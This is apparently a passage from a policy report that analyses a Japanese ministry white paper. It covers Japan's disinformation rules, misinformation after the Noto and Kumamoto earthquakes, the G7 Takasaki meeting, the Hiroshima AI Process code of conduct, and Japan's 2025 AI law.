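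The ministry doesn't consider whether Japan should adopt something similar. This is a gap in its argument, because a feed without profiling directly addresses filter bubbles. Such a feed would not end the attention economy, but it is more specific than anything the ministry proposes for Japan.

### What Japan did next

In November 2023 the ministry set up a panel on the "soundness" of information flows online. The panel's background paper covers disinformation, platforms and generative AI together. The term "soundness" carries over from the white paper's "sound information space" and is close to what international bodies call information integrity, which means that people can find accurate information and trust its source.

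Binding rules followed in April 2025, when the Information Distribution Platform Act took effect. It requires designated large platforms to handle removal requests properly and to publish an annual report on what they did. A blog post by Wakasugi on ITmedia lists the nine companies and 15 services that the government had designated by June 2026, including YouTube, X, TikTok, Facebook and Instagram. On 31 August the ministry added four more operators, including those of the art site pixiv and the publishing site note, according to INTERNET Watch's *総務省、「pixiv」「note」など情プラ法の「大規模プラットフォーム事業者」に追加* (2026).

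The Act mainly covers posts that infringe someone's rights, such as defamatory ones. A false picture of a flood may not infringe anyone's rights, so the voluntary approach still covered much of what had worried the ministry in 2023.

Elections became an exception. In June 2026 a lower-house committee unanimously approved a bill requiring platforms to reduce the harm that disinformation and similar material does to elections, the Communist Party's newspaper reported in *選挙ＳＮＳ規制法案可決* (2026). In October the ministry published draft guidelines, whose recommendations include cutting off payments to accounts and putting warnings on AI-made images, according to Akinai's *選挙の偽情報対策、大手SNSに推奨措置の指針案* (2026).

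Elsewhere the ministry has kept to its original method of asking companies to improve voluntarily. In November 2026 a new minister, asked about investment scams that impersonate celebrities in advertisements, promised to keep encouraging "voluntary improvement". Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *なりすまし詐欺広告、総務相「自主的な改善を促す」* (2026), which reports the promise, also says that four large companies had disclosed too little about the advertisements they removed, a problem that monitoring had revealed.

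### From Noto to Kumamoto

Later surveys suggest the wider problem has persisted. The share of respondents who had seen hurtful posts online, a measure of abuse rather than false information, was 50.9% in the 2023 edition and 60.6% in a 2024 survey that the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications cites in its 2025 edition. According to the security company Trend Micro, a ministry survey published in May 2025 found that one in four people who had encountered false information had passed it on in some way.

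After the Noto earthquake on 1 January 2024, researchers at NICT examined about 1,100 posts from the first 24 hours that reported a need for rescue. They estimated that 104 were false, compared with one of 573 after the 2016 Kumamoto earthquake, according to a Fukui Prefecture newsletter for parents (2026). These figures are stronger evidence than a list of incidents because they include the total number of posts examined. But they are not evidence about AI, because people can write false pleas for help without it.

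The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications also reports X's count of about 100,000 posts containing the claim that the Noto earthquake was artificial. This count is harder to use because it can include posts that reject the claim.

A magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck Kumamoto on 28 July 2026, when AI video was far better than in 2022. Fake news broadcasts made with AI drew tens of thousands of views on YouTube, according to iNews24's *외국인이 폭발물 설치했다* (2026). But a written plea for rescue from a nonexistent address drew more than 300,000 views, and a post whose author claimed to have predicted the earthquake drew over 3.4 million.

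The Japan Fact-check Center found a similar pattern after an explosion at a shopping centre. Posts that wrongly blamed a gas-powered generator had at least 1.94 million views, it reports in *熊本地震でも広がるオンライン詐欺* (2026). Old footage was also a larger problem than AI video, according to *SNSのウソ画像を見破る方法* (studio pahoo, 2026), a personal website that draws on press reports. These individual examples and a second-hand comparison don't settle how much AI contributed, but they suggest that the most popular falsehoods still didn't need it.

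These incidents fit the ministry's account of the attention economy fairly well. Studio pahoo describes a shift since 2016 from pranks towards making money from views and scams. In August 2026, X replaced a scheme that paid users even for reposted material with one that pays only for original posts. X changed this incentive voluntarily, as the ministry wanted, though original posts can also be false.

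AI did cause harm that old footage could not. News On Japan's *Fake Images of Kumamoto Earthquake Spread Online* reports that a Kumamoto resident found a press photograph of himself that someone had apparently altered with AI. He called the altered image an insult to everyone in the area.

People may also be growing more suspicious. A ministry panel examined 1,800 YouTube comments posted after earthquakes and found that the share expressing doubt had risen about 1.7-fold from 3.89%, the figure for three earthquakes between 2016 and 2019, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *地震後の投稿に「本物？」と疑うコメント1.7倍* (2026). Literacy lessons aim to encourage such doubt, but Kimura writes in *Disaster misinformation raises stakes for Japan's social media users* that people increasingly question whether genuine disaster footage is AI-generated.

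## The official record of Japan's G7 presidency and the Hiroshima AI Process

The ministry expected international rules for AI to come through the G7, a group of seven large democracies whose meetings the European Union also attends. Its account of the G7 is a report on its own diplomacy, because Japan held the presidency in 2023 and Takeaki Matsumoto, the minister who signed the preface, co-chaired the meeting it describes at greatest length.

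Because the G7 texts are public, anyone can check the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' account of what governments agreed and intended to do. The texts can't show whether the agreements changed anything. The ministry is also not a neutral judge of Japan's part in them. The Japanese edition of the white paper says the ministers held their AI discussion under Japan's leadership, while the English translation says only that "Japan presided over" the meeting.

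### The Takasaki meeting

G7 digital ministers met in Takasaki, a city north-west of Tokyo, on 29 and 30 April 2023. Matsumoto chaired the meeting with Taro Kono, the digital minister, and Yasutoshi Nishimura, the minister of economy, trade and industry. Japan also invited India, Indonesia and Ukraine, along with the United Nations, the World Bank and three other international bodies.

Part 2 of the white paper by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications includes a three-page feature, *G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting in Takasaki, Gunma*, which lists six themes: cross-border data flows, secure infrastructure, an open internet, emerging technologies, responsible AI, and competition in digital markets. The ministers adopted a declaration with five annexes. Ten of the declaration's 59 paragraphs cover AI, and one of those ten covers generative AI.

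For AI, the ministers built on principles that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, had adopted in 2019. They wanted AI policy to respect human rights and focus on the greatest risks. They also accepted that some members would pursue "trustworthy AI" through law and others through guidance, and wanted these approaches to work together. The G7 calls this AI governance interoperability. For example, if two countries recognise the same technical standard for testing an AI system, a company might need to test it only once.

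Japan had some claim to a leading role, since its communications minister had proposed guidelines for AI research and development at a G7 meeting in Takamatsu in 2016. The English text of the Takasaki declaration, published by the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, credits that year's discussion with contributing to the OECD principles.

### What the action plan commits members to

The ministers put their plans for interoperability in a one-page annex. In it, the G7 members:

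- resolve to raise awareness of international technical standards for AI, help more people take part in writing them, and encourage their adoption;
- "endeavor" to promote dialogue through a workshop or roundtable on risk assessment, auditing and possible certification;
- welcome work with the OECD, UNESCO and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an international expert initiative, on ways to measure whether AI is trustworthy;
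- seek to persuade developing and emerging economies to adopt the OECD principles.

The plan has no deadlines or budget and places no duty on any company. Its English title from the G7 refers to interoperability "between tools for trustworthy AI", while the ministry's title refers to the interoperability of AI governance, which sounds broader because governance includes laws as well as audits and standards. The ministry's title is defensible because the annex also discusses governance frameworks, but it could lead a reader to expect more than a programme of meetings and standards work.

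The ministry also made the promise on generative AI slightly firmer. The ministers wrote that they "plan to convene future G7 discussions", but according to the white paper, they agreed to hold talks as soon as possible. The white paper's wording probably came from Matsumoto's press conference. The Japanese Cabinet Office's one-page summary of the meeting, *G7デジタル・技術大臣会合の閣僚宣言における「責任あるAIとAIガバナンス」のポイント*, records Matsumoto describing an agreement to set up a forum promptly.

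The English edition contains a more serious mistake. On page 45, in the pages on generative AI, it says the ministers decided "to create an action plan" as soon as possible. The Japanese text says they agreed on the plan, and applies the urgency only to the talks on generative AI. *G7 agree to pursue ‘responsible AI’ amid rapid spread of ChatGPT use*, a Kyodo news agency report from the end of the meeting that ran in the South China Morning Post, also says the ministers endorsed a plan. The English edition gets this right six pages later, but anyone who read only the pages on generative AI would think the plan had yet to be written.

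### Disinformation and trusted data flows

The ministers called "information integrity" a challenge for trust in the digital economy. They planned to collect existing methods of dealing with disinformation and publish them at a UN internet forum in Kyoto that October. Their examples included helping users recognise and report disinformation, stopping people from profiting from it, and making platforms more accountable. They also encouraged companies to devote enough resources to each language and culture they operate in, and said that all such action must respect freedom of expression.

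The white paper mentions the planned collection but leaves out the examples. The first example, cutting off payments, bears directly on the attention economy, for which the ministry said it had found no solution. This wouldn't remove every reason to chase attention, but it would have helped against the site owners the ministry described, who spread false stories for advertising revenue. The ministers listed it only as something others were already doing and did not promise to require it.

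The declaration also covers Data Free Flow with Trust, Japan's 2019 proposal that data should move freely between countries as long as people can rely on its protection. The proposal is close to an international version of the white paper's theme. By April 2023 it had produced "few concrete results", according to Tech7, a group of technology industry bodies from the G7 countries.

The ministers responded by endorsing a new body, the Institutional Arrangement for Partnership, in which governments, companies and others would work on practical obstacles to data flows, such as differing privacy rules. They hoped to launch it within months. The English edition says they "established" it at Takasaki, although it had not yet launched. The translation also makes a finished action plan look unfinished.

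The proposal matters for AI because a chatbot's users, servers and training data may all be in different countries. In *AI に関する国際的なルールメイキングと生成 AI のインパクト*, a report for the Japanese information-policy organisation JIPDEC, 上河辺 (2023) treats reliable cross-border data flows as a precondition for international work on AI rules.

### When the Hiroshima AI Process began

G7 leaders met in Hiroshima from 19 to 21 May 2023 and issued their communiqué on the second day. The white paper gives four descriptions of what they decided about the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 forum on generative AI.

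| Part of the white paper | Account of the process |
|---|---|
| Minister's preface | The leaders' declaration included its launch |
| Pages on generative AI | The leaders agreed to create it by the end of the year |
| Section on international rules | The leaders agreed to create it (no date) |
| Feature on the G7 in Part 2 | The leaders told ministers to launch it and hold discussions within the year |

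The communiqué's end-of-year deadline could apply to setting up the Hiroshima AI Process or to holding its discussions. In the English wording quoted in Gulf Today's *G7 calls for responsible use of generative artificial intelligence* (2023), the leaders told ministers to establish the process, through a working group, "for discussions on generative AI by the end of this year". The deadline applies to setting up the process in the Japanese government's provisional translation, which 上河辺 quotes, but to the discussions in the ministry's feature on the G7.

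Slides dated 28 June from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *G7デジタル・技術大臣会合/G7広島サミット* (2023), show that the ministry launched the Hiroshima AI Process on 30 May with the Digital Agency and the economy ministry, and that it wanted results by the end of the year. The white paper's pages on generative AI carry a typesetting date of 20 June, so their statement that the process would be created within the year was already three weeks out of date, even though the ministry had launched the process itself.

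At the summit, the leaders had agreed only to hold discussions. They suggested subjects, including copyright and other intellectual property, transparency, disinformation and responsible use, but set no rules on any of them.

### What the ministry wanted from it

In the section on international rules, the ministry writes that developing AI, using it and "appropriate regulation" are all important. It doesn't explain what regulation would be appropriate or who should be regulated, but the passage ends with a promise to keep improving the conditions for using AI, in cooperation with other countries.

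This fits Japan's wider policy. In a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, Ichikawa (2025) describes an approach that favours innovation, interoperability and "soft law", meaning guidance that a government can revise quickly. Interoperability probably appeals to Japan because it would let Japanese companies work in stricter markets without Japan having to copy those markets' laws.

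The preface is more ambitious, and in it Matsumoto writes that Japan would like to lead discussions that extend from the G7 to the rest of the world. Starting with a small group of allies makes agreement easier, but other countries then receive a text they had little part in writing. The working group consisted of G7 representatives and did not include China. The United Nations, which has a much wider membership to draw on, was planning its own AI advisory body at about the same time.

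### From a questionnaire to a code of conduct

The Hiroshima AI Process had no results when the white paper went to press. In June 2023, Japan sent G7 members a questionnaire, and the OECD analysed the answers. 上河辺 reports that every respondent named disinformation and the manipulation of opinion as a risk of generative AI, and most named threats to intellectual property and privacy. These few responses are evidence of what governments feared, not of how often the harm occurred, but they show that the Japanese ministry's emphasis on disinformation was widely shared.

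Ministers met online on 7 September and endorsed the OECD's report along with work towards international principles. On 30 October 2023, G7 leaders welcomed a set of guiding principles and a more detailed code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Under the code, developers should look for risks before and after release, publish what their systems can and cannot do, protect them against attack, and help people identify AI-made content. The leaders called on developers to commit to the code and said governments would review and update both texts as necessary.

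The G7 made considerable progress in five months. The white paper could only list subjects for discussion, but the code set out what G7 governments expected of companies.

Japan then took the process beyond the G7. In May 2024 the prime minister, Fumio Kishida, announced a Friends Group of 49 countries and regions, most of them OECD members, according to CSIS's *Shaping Global AI Governance*. By March 2026 the group had 66 members, according to its action plan for the year (Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, 2026), and 38 companies and other organisations had joined a separate community of partners. On this measure Japan achieved what Matsumoto had hoped for. But members only have to support the "spirit" of the process, so the count is a better guide to Japan's diplomatic reach than to how anyone develops AI.

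A reporting framework followed in February 2025, under which companies voluntarily describe through the OECD how they apply the code. The 2026 plan, also voluntary, has events running into the autumn. It includes workshops on the reporting framework and AI courses for member countries, and Singapore and Japan are comparing the code with the guide to AI governance used in South-East Asia.

### Whether a voluntary code is enough

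A company can ignore the code, or endorse it and change very little. Careful testing costs money and can delay a product, so companies that comply may lose ground to those that don't, as with voluntary action on disinformation. G7 leaders can ask companies to commit, but the code gives no regulator the power to punish those that refuse.

Defenders of the code reply that the G7 countries have different legal systems and could not have agreed on one binding law so quickly, if at all. A common code lets each government put the same expectations into its own laws or guidance. CSIS's *The Path to Trustworthy AI* presents interoperability between national frameworks as the way to put the G7's shared values into practice. Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025), in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, treat the code as the flagship document of the process but want to develop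 it towards a common framework that protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

Binding rules can also exist beside a voluntary code. In June 2023, data protection authorities from the G7 countries said that developers and providers of generative AI must obey existing law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, was drafting an AI treaty that would be open to countries outside Europe. The treaty would require its parties to act through their own legal systems. The case for the code is weaker if governments treat it as a substitute for binding rules.

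The evidence from company reporting is limited. In the Friends Group's 2026 plan, the American AI company Anthropic says it uses the framework to report on its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing the risks of more capable models. Google and Microsoft describe other ways of publishing information, such as Google's "model cards", which document individual models. Companies that don't mention the framework may still have used it, since the plan isn't a register of reports.

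These reports make it easier to compare what companies promise and to notice what they leave out. But companies write their own reports, and a description of a safety test doesn't prove that the company ran it well or acted on the result.

There is also little evidence so far that the code makes different legal systems work together. The 2026 plan proposes a study of this, led by the Japanese ministry, Singapore's media regulator and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea. The plan gives no example of a regulator accepting a Hiroshima report in place of its own paperwork. The defenders' argument explains well why the G7 chose a voluntary code, but governments have yet to show the code's practical benefit.

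### Japan's 2025 AI law

Japan passed an AI law in May 2025, three months after the reporting framework appeared, according to a timeline by the country's AI safety institute (Japan AISI, 2025). The law promotes AI research and use, and sets no penalties for companies that fail to cooperate with government policy. It is binding but keeps much of the "soft law" approach Ichikawa describes. More detailed expectations of companies remain in guidance, including the *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2* (Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, 2026), which has a section on the Hiroshima guiding principles.
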